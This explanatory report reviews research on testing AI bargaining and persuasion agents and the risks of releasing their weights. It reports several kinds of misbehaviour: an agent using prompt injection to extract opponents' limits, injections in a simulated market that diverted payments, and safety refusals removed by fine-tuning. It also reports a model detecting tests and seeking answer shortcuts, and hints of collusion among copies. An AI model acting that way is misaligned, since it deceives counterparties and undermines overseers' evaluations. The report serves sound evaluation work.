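Suppose the agent is buying surgical gloves for a hospital that already has an offer of £100 a case from another supplier. That offer is the hospital's best fallback option, so the agent should refuse to pay more than £100. The supplier it is negotiating with loses money below £80. Any price between £80 and £100 is better for both sides than no deal, and negotiators call this range the zone of possible agreement. If the two settle at £86, the hospital gains £14 a case and the supplier £6, so the agent has won 70% of the £20 available.

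The price alone would not show how well the agent did. If the rival offer had been £90, the same £86 would have given the hospital only £4 of a possible £10. Experimenters therefore set both sides' limits themselves. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had AI agents haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The seller's agent knew the wholesale cost and the buyer's agent had a budget, which in some trials was 20% below that cost, so the right result was no deal. Yet some sellers accepted less than the goods had cost them, and some buyers went over budget. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) links such failures to biases that remain common in more capable models.

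A lab should consider the share a model wins in each deal together with the number of deals it closes. In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate on completed sales but closed few, while GPT-3.5 closed many at low margins. GPT-4.1 balanced the two and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

Good negotiators also find ways to enlarge the gain. Suppose that monthly rather than weekly deliveries would save the glove supplier £6 a case and cost the hospital £2 a case in storage. The switch would raise the joint gain from £20 to £24, but an agent that haggles only over price will miss the extra £4. Timing matters too, because delay in reaching a deal can erase the gain. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies agents bargaining over supply contracts, and compares when they agree and how they divide the gain against theoretically ideal play. It notes that when firms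 automate purchasing, an agent's systematic errors can spread across many contracts.

Because the experimenters know each side's real limits, they can also check whether the agent's claims about them are true. Keeping quiet about the £100 offer is ordinary discretion, but inventing an offer of £85 is deception. Afterwards, the other side can rate how the agent treated it and say whether it would deal with the agent again. If the agent gets gloves for £81 by lying, the hospital may lose a supplier.

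### The MIT competition

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run by researchers at MIT, in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini. Every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. The researchers scored the value an agent claimed, the value both sides created, the number of turns, and how the other side rated the encounter.

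The agent that claimed the most value ranked in the bottom 4% for the other side's satisfaction, so a lab that measured only value claimed would have preferred it to the agent with the best combined score. The first agent used prompt injection, inserting text that another AI mistakes for an instruction, to get its opponents to reveal what they would accept. It then pushed back whenever they offered less. The agent with the best combined score worked out a detailed plan before each negotiation and kept it hidden. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for satisfaction.

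Agents instructed to be warm closed more deals, and so earned more overall in the lease and job negotiations, but they earned less per completed deal than colder agents. Part of this difference may arise because the per-deal comparison leaves out failed negotiations. If a warm agent closes a difficult deal for a small gain and a cold agent walks away with nothing, the small gain lowers the warm agent's average, while the cold agent's average doesn't change. A lab should count a failed negotiation as a gain of zero.

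The satisfaction scores came from other AI agents, but they may give some indication of how people would feel. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people negotiate with the agents, and human and AI ratings were moderately correlated (0.54). However, each negotiation was a single encounter, so nobody negotiated again with an agent that had exploited them.

### A simulated market

A hospital usually has many suppliers to choose from, and a test with one buyer and one seller leaves out that choice. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which up to 100 customers' agents dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The researchers scored each purchase by this rule:

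utility = value × fit − price

Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice what the items usually cost. If a meal usually costs $12, an agent that gets the right one for $10 scores 24 − 10 = 14. An agent that pays $10 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scores −10.

When the market showed each agent the three best matches, customers' total gain came close to the maximum possible with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With ordinary search, lengthening the list of results from three to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

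The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injections that the researchers planted in business descriptions, yet in some conditions it always took the first offer. Smaller open-weight models were much easier to manipulate, and prompt injection often diverted all of their payments.

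A selling agent could therefore get an excellent score on a lab's test just by replying quickly. The test should hold response times equal or vary them deliberately, and it should include several kinds of buyer. Bansal and colleagues used only AI agents and invented customers, so their results don't show whether people would accept the first offer as readily.

### Do people with weaker agents lose out?

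When two agents haggle over a price, the stronger one gains whatever the weaker one concedes. Zhu and colleagues found that the average discount depended more on which model was selling than on which was buying. It varied by up to 14.9 percentage points across sellers facing a GPT-3.5 buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers facing a GPT-3.5 seller.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI negotiation with people's own belongings. Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents with $100 each then traded on their behalf over Slack without consulting them again. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone in two of them, and in the other two each person had an even chance of being represented by a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. One of the all-Opus markets was real, and the employees exchanged goods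 according to its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000.

People did worse when Haiku negotiated for them than when Opus did. They completed about two fewer deals, received $2.68 less for the same item when selling, and paid $2.45 more when buying. These differences are sizeable because the median price was only $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku, to the same buyer. The price estimates cover only completed deals, so they may also reflect Opus's choice of trading partners.

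It is less certain that people failed to notice. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets without telling them which model had acted for them. Of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. With so few people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus.

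Participants also gave the two models' deals nearly identical fairness ratings, 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. But the scale ran from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), so deals that were unfair in opposite directions could average out to 4. The experiment therefore shows that the disadvantage was not obvious even to people who could compare results, and outside an experiment they would have only one result.

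Anthropic found no clear benefit from telling an agent to bargain aggressively, whereas the MIT entrants' instructions made a large difference. Anthropic's employees mostly expressed preferences about style in an interview that took less than ten minutes. The MIT entrants could test and revise their prompts over several days, and some attacked the other agents' weaknesses.

People who face a stronger agent don't always lose when they negotiate over more than price. In *Choose Your Agent* by Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each colour was worth a different amount to each player. In one version, players could let an AI delegate make their moves. Those who never used it for an offer gained 21.6% more than people in earlier games without AI, perhaps because the delegates proposed trades that were better for everyone. The evidence is weak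 because the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and skilled players may have preferred to act for themselves.

Most people in that experiment did not want to hand over control. When asked which kind of help they would choose in future, 44% picked an adviser whose suggestions they could change and 19% picked the delegate. When people changed the adviser's offers, they made the trades smaller more often than they made them larger. A test of an agent acting alone may therefore overstate what cautious users would get from it, but it may be more accurate for fraudsters, who have less reason to be cautious.

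### Separating coalition skill from a strong position

A party can do well in a group negotiation because it negotiates skilfully or because the others need its votes. Suppose three parties with 50, 49 and 1 votes have to divide 100 points, and any group with at least 51 votes can decide the split. The largest party can form a majority with either of the others, but the two smaller parties have only 50 votes between them and cannot win without it. The party with 49 votes is therefore in no stronger a position than the party with one.

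The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, expresses this in numbers. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains it by imagining that the players join a group one at a time. Each player gets credit for what it adds on joining, averaged over all possible orders:

Shapley value of *i* = average of [*v*(earlier players and *i*) − *v*(earlier players)]

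Here *v* is what a group can obtain by itself, which in this game is 1 if the group has a majority and 0 otherwise. The party that completes the majority therefore gets all the credit.

| Order of joining | Running total of votes | Party that completes the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 49, 1 | 50, 99, 100 | 49 |
| 50, 1, 49 | 50, 51, 100 | 1 |
| 49, 50, 1 | 49, 99, 100 | 50 |
| 49, 1, 50 | 49, 50, 100 | 50 |
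| 1, 50, 49 | 1, 51, 100 | 50 |
| 1, 49, 50 | 1, 50, 100 | 50 |

The largest party completes the majority in four of the six orders and each of the others in one, so the Shapley values are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. With 100 points to divide, the benchmarks are 66.7, 16.7 and 16.7. An agent in the one-vote seat that wins 25 points on average beats its benchmark by 8.3. An agent in the largest seat that wins 60 gets more than twice as many points but falls 6.7 below its benchmark.

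Establishing such a difference takes many games. Suppose the agent in the one-vote seat wins 50 points in half its games and nothing in the rest. After 20 games, its average of 25 has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the agent might be no better than the benchmark. After 100 games, the margin is about 5 points.

The Shapley value is also a poor forecast of what players will get. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) points out that it is hard to tell which players are weak, even under fairly simple rules. A player who is unsure may offer a partner more than necessary, or offer something to everyone. If people in the one-vote seat usually win 30 points, an agent that wins 25 is worse than average. If the two smaller parties instead keep underbidding each other to join the largest, both could end up with almost nothing. A lab should therefore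 also put people and the reference model in the same seat and compare their results with the agent's.

Rotating the seats makes the test depend less on theory. Each agent plays every seat equally often against the same opponents. The three seats share 100 points, so the average is 33.3 whatever each seat is worth. An agent that wins 70, 20 and 25 points in the three seats averages 38.3, which is five points above an equal share. Duffy and colleagues always had the model they were ranking play France in Diplomacy. This was a fair way to compare models, but it tested them in only one position. The lab should also rotate who speaks first, because the first offer mattered so much in Microsoft's market.

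Comparing the same game with and without messages is also useful. When Duffy and colleagues removed the messages, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 grew from 0.65 points to 3.1. They suggested that o3's good relations with other players had made it reluctant to take their territory, so an agent can evidently be good at building relations and gain little from them.

### Getting into a deal and getting good terms

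An agent can do badly in a coalition game either because nobody wants it as a partner or because it joins on poor terms. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, measured these two problems separately. They had 2,234 Americans divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal, so every player had equal power. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but all of them were people.

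In mixed groups, players labeled as AI earned about 18% less per round than players labeled as human. They were included in 83.5% of the final agreements, compared with 88.2% for the other players. This difference in inclusion accounted for 29% of the earnings gap, and the rest came from smaller payoffs when they were included. A test that recorded only who joined the winning coalition would have missed most of the disadvantage. The gap was about the same when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a person, so a hospital might get worse terms by sending an agent, even if the agent bargained as well as a human buyer.

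Given these results, a lab should test the agent both with and without telling participants that it is an AI, and debrief them afterwards. Participants who are told may offer the agent less than they would offer someone they took for a person. A score from disclosed tests alone would then underestimate how well the agent does when its user hides that it is an AI, which anyone running downloaded weights could try to do.

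### Werewolf and Mafia

Developers also test social skills with Werewolf, a version of the party game Mafia. A few players secretly belong to a team that eliminates someone each night. During the day, the surviving players talk, then vote to remove a suspect. The secret team has to lie convincingly, and everyone else has to work out whom to trust.

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran about 31,000 eight-player games of Werewolf among leading models. They warn that a simple win rate mixes a model's skill with the luck of its assigned role, as happens with seats in a voting game. They therefore estimated each model's skill separately for each role. In the platform's poker games, they controlled for luck by playing every sequence of cards twice, with the players' seats and hands swapped.

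The researchers describe Werewolf as a test of negotiation, coalition-building and deception. It seems a better test of deception than of coalition-building, because the rules assign the teams and the werewolves know each other from the start. Players don't have to find partners, agree on how to divide the rewards or stop an ally from accepting a better offer.

Even the evidence on deception is limited. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) compared 35 games of Mafia played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 played by people. The researchers gave partial transcripts to GPT-4-Turbo and asked it to name the two mafia players. It found at least one of them in 52% of the AI transcripts and 59% of the human ones, and the researchers concluded that AI deceived more effectively.

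That conclusion is too strong for the data. The percentages come from 111 AI transcripts and 87 human ones, many of them earlier and later stages of the same game. Even if each had been a separate game, the standard error of the difference would be about seven points, larger than the difference itself. The AI players also wrote about 110 words per message and the people about six, so the detector's input differed greatly between the two groups. People and AI never played each other, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-4o could have fooled a person.

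*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) goes beyond counting wins by measuring how an accusation in Werewolf changes other agents' beliefs about both the accuser and the accused. A lab could adapt this method to coalitions by testing, for instance, whether its agent can make two hospitals in a buying group distrust each other, and whether the hospitals come to distrust the agent too.

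AI players may still react differently from people. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, found that large models revised their beliefs roughly according to probability theory. People often don't, for example because they cling to what they already believe. The researchers were able to make models imitate several of these habits, which would make simulated partners more varied. But an alliance among people also involves reputations, contracts and relationships outside the negotiation, and its members usually object to lies that Werewolf players expect. A high score in Werewolf is therefore a reason to test an agent for deception in realistic negotiations, but it is little evidence of whether the agent could hold a group of people together.

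### Lasting alliances and copies of one agent

None of these experiments followed an alliance for long. In the study by Godazgar and colleagues, players bargained for ten rounds of at most two minutes each, and a deal became final once it had held for ten seconds. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) has AI agents stand in for Belgian parties negotiating a coalition, then compares their agreement with the one the real parties adopted. The comparison helps show whether the agents can predict what the parties would agree to, but not whether the coalition would survive a crisis.

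A hospital buying group has to last for years while suppliers tempt its members with private discounts. A lab could test a small part of this by having its agent organise a group of paid participants over several weeks while another agent offers them money to leave. The lab could then record how many stayed, what its agent promised them and whether it kept those promises.

The experiments also do not show what many copies of one agent would do together. All the agents in Anthropic's market were versions of Claude, but each worked for a different person, and the researchers did not test whether they favoured one another. One exchange hinted that they might recognise a shared identity. When an agent asked to buy 19 ping-pong balls as a gift for itself, the seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude". Bansal and colleagues mention earlier studies in which pairs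 of agents colluded, but leave coordinated attacks by many agents to future work.

The voting game shows how much agents could gain by coordinating. If separate agents hold the seats with 49 and 1 votes, their benchmarks add up to 33.3 points. If two copies of one agent hold those seats and refuse to make separate deals, the largest party faces a single bloc with 50 votes and can no longer play them off against each other. Neither side can reach 51 votes without the other, so the party and the bloc have equal Shapley values, and the copies' joint benchmark rises to 50 points.

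Small hospitals gain in the same way when they negotiate as a bloc, which the bargaining agent is meant to help them do. The same behaviour among agents for rival suppliers would keep prices high. Someone with the weights could also run fifty copies of the agent and pass them off as independent buyers, with no provider watching for linked accounts.

A lab can test for this by first giving the two smaller seats to different models, then giving them to copies of its agent. In both cases, the lab should instruct each model to serve only its own client. If the copies win a clearly larger joint share than the different models did, they may be coordinating without being told to. The lab should then repeat the test with instructions to cooperate, because a user who wanted a cartel would ask for one.

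## Testing what outsiders could make of the weights

The tests described so far measure a bargaining agent as the lab built it. If the lab publishes the weights, other people will alter the agent, and some will try to make it more persuasive or less honest. The lab therefore also has to test versions of the agent that it would never offer to customers.

### Why a hosted model's results do not carry over

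Suppose testers ask the hosted agent 1,000 times to invent a rival offer, and it complies only ten times. In the other cases, either a filter on the lab's servers stopped the attempt or the model refused. Someone with the weights can run the agent without the filter and fine-tune away the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models to disable their safeguards.

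Refusals to persuade seem to be just as easy to remove. In *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) tested how often models would try to talk a simulated user into harmful acts such as kidnapping. The accompanying paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), reports that GPT-4o tried in 48% to 91% of cases, depending on the type of harm, and in 93% to 100% after the researchers fine-tuned it to ignore its safety training. They counted attempts rather than changed minds, so the result shows that the model refused less often, but not whether it became more persuasive.

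Someone with the weights can also give the agent things it lacked in the lab's tests, such as web search, records of earlier conversations or a list of customers. An agent that remembers what a hospital's buyer said last month may bargain better than one that starts afresh. A hosted test can also overstate what a downloader could do, because a commercial service may include search and memory that the downloader would have to rebuild.

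### What makes a model more persuasive

How much an outsider could improve the agent depends on what makes a model persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports on conversations, lasting nine minutes on average, that 76,977 British adults each had with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The table gives the average gain from each change studied. The reward model is the one described earlier, which picks the most promising of several draft replies.

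| Change | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | Could someone with open weights do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | Only by choosing a larger model |
| A prompt that asks for facts and evidence, instead of a basic one | 2.29 | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 | Yes, if they have the information |
| A reward model, used with open-weight models | 2.32 | Yes, with enough data on past conversations |
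| GPT-4o of March 2025, instead of August 2024 | 3.50 | Only with training methods as good as OpenAI's |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers had trained them all for conversation in the same way, but size made no reliable difference among models that companies had trained by their own methods. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them came from OpenAI's later training. An outsider cannot enlarge a published model, but the prompt and the reward model each added more persuasiveness than a tenfold increase in computing power would have.

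Personalisation had a small effect, never more than one point with any method. This somewhat eases the fear that AI will use personal data to find each listener's weak spot. However, the models had only details such as a participant's age, party and reasons for holding an opinion. A fraudster who knows about someone's debts or recent bereavement may gain much more from personalisation.

Using the reward model to choose replies raised the effect of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model was built on GPT-4o, so an outsider working only with open weights would need another model to choose the replies. One of today's best open-weight models could probably do this, since they are far more capable than the 2024 GPT-4o, but the study did not test it.

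Llama had plenty of room to improve, because the researchers had given it only basic conversational training. Closed models that companies had already refined gained just 0.63 points on average from a reward model. But the researchers thought their method understated what was possible, since the reward model only compared replies written under the same prompt. A reward model that could also choose between prompts might do better.

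### The cost in accuracy

Most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The researchers used an AI model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. The model rated 81% of the claims as accurate. When the researchers prompted the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The reward model lowered the accuracy of the open-weight models by 2.2 percentage points.

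The researchers also estimated the effect of the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and training. It would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. Conversations in these conditions contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16%. A listener would therefore hear between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about one.

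The inaccurate claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Forcing a model to be accurate might therefore do little to make it less persuasive when there is a good honest case for its position. Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories had a different result, probably because few true facts support a false theory.

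The main consequence for a lab is that someone with modest resources may be able to make its model several points more persuasive than it was at release. The agent may also become less truthful in the process, even if nobody asks it to lie.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in two fields. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that testing whether a model refuses harmful requests covers only the released version, which a determined attacker would alter. They assumed an attacker who had technical experts, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

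The researchers rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. They also trained it in biology with web browsing, and in cyberattacks. They compared its performance with that of o3, a closed OpenAI model, and three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking).

In biology, the altered model improved substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own tests. It was generally the best of the open-weight models, but usually by a small margin. In cybersecurity, the training barely helped. The model had already practiced long tasks extensively, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Further training therefore helps some abilities more than others, so a lab cannot infer how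 much it would improve persuasion from how much it improved biology.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model did not reach the "High" level of risk in either field. Wallace and colleagues say their findings contributed to the decision to publish. Outside experts reviewed the method and made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. For example, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting, built from procedures that experts had used themselves and that were not available online.

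One weakness of the comparison with other open-weight models is that OpenAI put much effort into strengthening its own model but did not train its competitors in the same way. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was, a reasonable error for a cautious developer, but it also meant that nobody learned how dangerous the other models could become. Wallace and colleagues also warn about relying on such comparisons at all, because a series of releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level.

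OpenAI did not extend the exercise to persuasion. It chose the two fields from the three categories of severe risk that its policy tracked; the third was AI that improves itself. The model card lists no persuasion test. The closest test it lists checks whether the model resists prompts designed to trick it into producing abuse, disinformation or hate. The unaltered model gave a safe answer 99.3% of the time, but Wallace and colleagues had shown that a little further training could almost eliminate refusals.

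A worst-case test of persuasion would have been harder to run, because software cannot grade attempts at persuasion as reliably as answers to biology questions. A model trained to persuade simulated listeners may learn tricks that work only on them. But the levers study, a preprint released the month before gpt-oss, had shown that researchers could use records of real conversations instead.

### Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro

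A more recent assessment did include manipulation. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, paid the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI to evaluate the version of V4 Pro launched in August 2026. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings and that the fee did not depend on them. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) counts 36 evaluations: 16 of dangerous abilities, 13 of the model's behaviour and 7 of its resistance to attack. Concordia compared the model with its April predecessor and with GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

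The new model was less capable of covert manipulation than its predecessor because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more likely than its predecessor to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely to avoid it than the other models. Manipulation being easy to spot is only limited reassurance, because influence does not have to be covert. In Google DeepMind's experiments, ordinary one-sided argument seemed to account for most of the tested model's influence.

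Attacks affected the model's safety scores much more than the change of version did. When testers used prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and adapted them as they went, the scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area of risk. Adding guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. People who run the weights themselves get that improvement only if they install guardrails, which a fraudster has no reason to do.

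Concordia concluded that a model with weaker dangerous abilities can still be riskier to deploy. V4 Pro was behind the best models in all five areas tested, but it broke safety rules much more often without guardrails than with them. The evaluators also urged caution about some of their results. On certain well-known tests, the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, so it might behave differently elsewhere. It also tended to look for shortcuts, such as searching for the answers.

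Concordia worked through an API and did not see inside the model, so its attacks show what people can do with clever prompts. Someone who retrains the weights may be able to do more, so the reported falls are best read as a minimum. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) mentions an earlier test in which the research group FAR.AI also found the model's built-in safeguards brittle.

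Testing before release is much more useful when the developer cannot take the weights back. Concordia published its report more than three months after DeepSeek launched the model. Stan reports that Tencent, another Chinese company, had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release.

### Which protections might survive release

A protection survives release only if it is part of the weights and hard to reverse. Filtering the training data is the most promising way to create such a protection. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering method that used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, although it also discarded many harmless documents.

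Partial filtering may achieve little. OpenAI removed hazardous biological material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without halving those datasets. The two did about equally well on biology tests.

Filtering is better at removing hazardous facts, which appear in particular documents, than persuasive skill, which a model can learn from almost any text. The levers study suggests that models persuade largely by producing many relevant claims, so a developer who wanted a less persuasive model would have to remove much of its knowledge of taxes, hospitals and other subjects people argue about.

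Removing only the harmful examples would probably fail too. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned a small open-weight model on harmless examples of persuasion, then measured how often it tried to persuade people without being told to. The rate rose from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories and from zero to 4% on plainly harmful topics. The study did not measure whether these attempts would have worked. Still, a hospital that fine-tuned the bargaining agent on its own polite negotiations might unintentionally make it pushier about other subjects.

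Filtering the training data could still keep some sensitive information out of the weights, such as customers' price limits and transcripts of successful scams. An outsider would then have to obtain these separately, although the agent would keep its general ability to bargain.

Developers can also try to train a model to resist later tampering. Casper and colleagues think that such methods can at best make harmful fine-tuning burdensome, since enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard. With persuasion, a charity and a fraudster might fine-tune the agent in nearly the same way, so a model that resisted one would also resist the other. Resistance to fine-tuning also would not stop anyone from using a reward model, which leaves the persuader's weights unchanged.

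The lab could also publish the model as it was before its training in bargaining. Outsiders would then have to repeat that training to get the full agent. The protection this offers depends on how hard the training would be for them to repeat. The lab can estimate this by attempting the training itself with the resources an outsider would have.

### A minimum test plan

Before testing, the lab should write down which attackers it is worried about. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The scheme was designed for weapons and cyberattacks, but it also works for fraud. One profile might be a fraud ring of five people with a programmer, £10,000 and three months. Another might be a company or government agency with machine-learning engineers and £1 million. The ring could not afford the £158,000 that a large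 set of persuasive conversations might cost, but it could download an improved agent if someone else published one. The lab should therefore not dismiss the more demanding attack just because few people could carry it out.

The lab can then compare five versions.

| Version | Preparation | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as released | Ordinary instructions, no guardrails | What most downloaders would get |
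| Agent with simple changes | No refusals, and the best prompt found in a fixed time | What the fraud ring could do by itself |
| Strengthened agent | Further training for persuasion and bargaining, with search and memory added | What a well-funded group could make |
| Reference model with simple changes | The same time and effort as for the agent | What the ring could do already |
| Strengthened reference model | The same training, search and memory as for the agent | What the well-funded group could do already |

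With 700 people for each version and another 700 in a control group, the lab would need 4,200 conversations. At £2.80 each, paying participants would cost about £11,800. Training the strengthened versions would cost more, especially if the lab had to collect new conversations for the training.

Strengthening the reference model as well as the agent can change the conclusion. Suppose the strengthened agent moves opinions by 15 points, the strengthened reference model by 13 and the unaltered reference model by 9. With both models strengthened, publishing the agent would appear to add only 2 points. Comparing it with the unaltered reference model would inflate that to 6. With 700 people per version and the spread of answers assumed earlier, the margin of error is also about 2 points, so the lab would need a larger test to be confident that the agent had any advantage.

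The lab should also run all five versions through the bargaining tests and voting games, rotating the seats. It can run these against AI agents first, then repeat the tests that gave the most worrying results with people. It should record how often each version invents offers or breaks promises when the person instructing it wants it to. Every test with people should use harmless topics, and the researchers should correct any false claims afterwards.

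The strengthened agent is more dangerous than anything the lab plans to publish, so only a few people should have access to it. OpenAI did not release its altered versions of gpt-oss. The lab should show outside reviewers the plan while there is still time to change it, and decide beforehand which results would stop the release. It should also check for new open-weight models shortly before publishing. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss, and OpenAI added them to its comparison.

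A good result can still go out of date, because people will keep finding better ways to train the same weights. The two versions of GPT-4o that differed by 3.5 points were less than eight months apart. If the strengthened agent scores only two or three points below the level at which the lab would refuse to publish, the lab should assume that someone will eventually train the weights to reach that level.

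## From experimental effects to harm in the world

A test may show that the strengthened bargaining agent moves opinions by 15 points on a rating scale, but that shift is not itself a harm. Harm occurs when someone uses the agent on people outside the test, who then vote, pay or make concessions when they otherwise would not have. To estimate how much harm publishing the weights would add, a lab has to trace the steps from the agent's ability to the harmful act and identify which ones the release would change.

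### From an ability to a damaging act

In security, a threat model is an account of who might cause a harm and how. A threat model for persuasion has to explain who would want to use the system and how they would reach an audience. For harm to follow, people in that audience must talk with the system long enough to be persuaded, the effect must last until they can act on it, and their action must do damage.

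| Step | Political influence | Fraud | Pressure on one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor and motive | A campaign, lobby group or foreign government that wants votes or a change of policy | Criminals who want money | Anyone who wants a particular decision, or revenge for one |
| Access | Large numbers of voters, through texts, social media or an app | Many strangers, of whom only a few need to reply | One person, whose contact details may be public |
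| Willingness to talk | Several minutes on a subject many people avoid | Days or weeks | Sometimes none, because the attacker can address colleagues or the public instead |
| How long the effect must last | Until polling day | Until the payment | Until the decision |
| Damaging act | A vote won by deception | A transfer of money | A concession, a resignation or silence |

The damaging act is hardest to identify in politics, because campaigns are supposed to persuade voters. Persuasion becomes harmful if the campaign deceives people or hides who is behind it. An estimate of changed votes therefore measures influence, only part of which may be harm.

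A lab that has measured only an agent's persuasiveness has one of several numbers it needs to estimate the agent's effect in the world, and these numbers multiply. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 people and 2% of them hold a conversation with the agent. If a fifth of those change their minds, half of those still hold the new view on polling day, and half of those vote, the campaign gains 100 votes. Doubling the agent's persuasiveness would raise the gain to 200 votes, but so would doubling the share of people who converse with it.

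Most of the measured effect fades within months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the later British experiments, about 15% remained after five to ten months. A campaign that persuaded people in spring would have little of its gain left by an autumn election, unless it talked to them again. Hackenburg and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it.

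### Eight weeks with a persuasive chatbot

Most persuasion experiments pay people to have the conversation, so they cannot show how many would have chosen to have it. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) instead studied 3,160 people over eight weeks. One randomly assigned group had a custom-built chatbot that, without saying so, argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an unmodified chatbot, and a third had an unmodified chatbot followed by a single conversation that openly aimed to persuade them.

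Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one overt conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, the effects would be about 1 and 9 points. That makes the overt effect similar to those in earlier experiments, so poor arguments by the AI probably don't explain the weak stealth effect.

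Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into conversations that openly try to persuade them. Kalla's evidence is the best so far on ordinary use, but it leaves several possibilities open.

The stealth result is an average over everyone in the group, including anyone who never mentioned the policy. If only one participant in ten raised the topic, and each moved by 0.34 standard deviations, the average would also be 0.034. The average is the right figure for a similar chatbot and topic, because it already allows for how rarely the subject comes up. It may be too low for a chatbot that brings up the subject itself, or for subjects that people often ask about, such as their own health and money.

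The estimate is also imprecise. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the standard error would be about 0.04 standard deviations before any adjustment for people's earlier views. The true effect of stealth could then be zero or a little over three times the estimate. Even the larger effect would be only a third of the overt effect.

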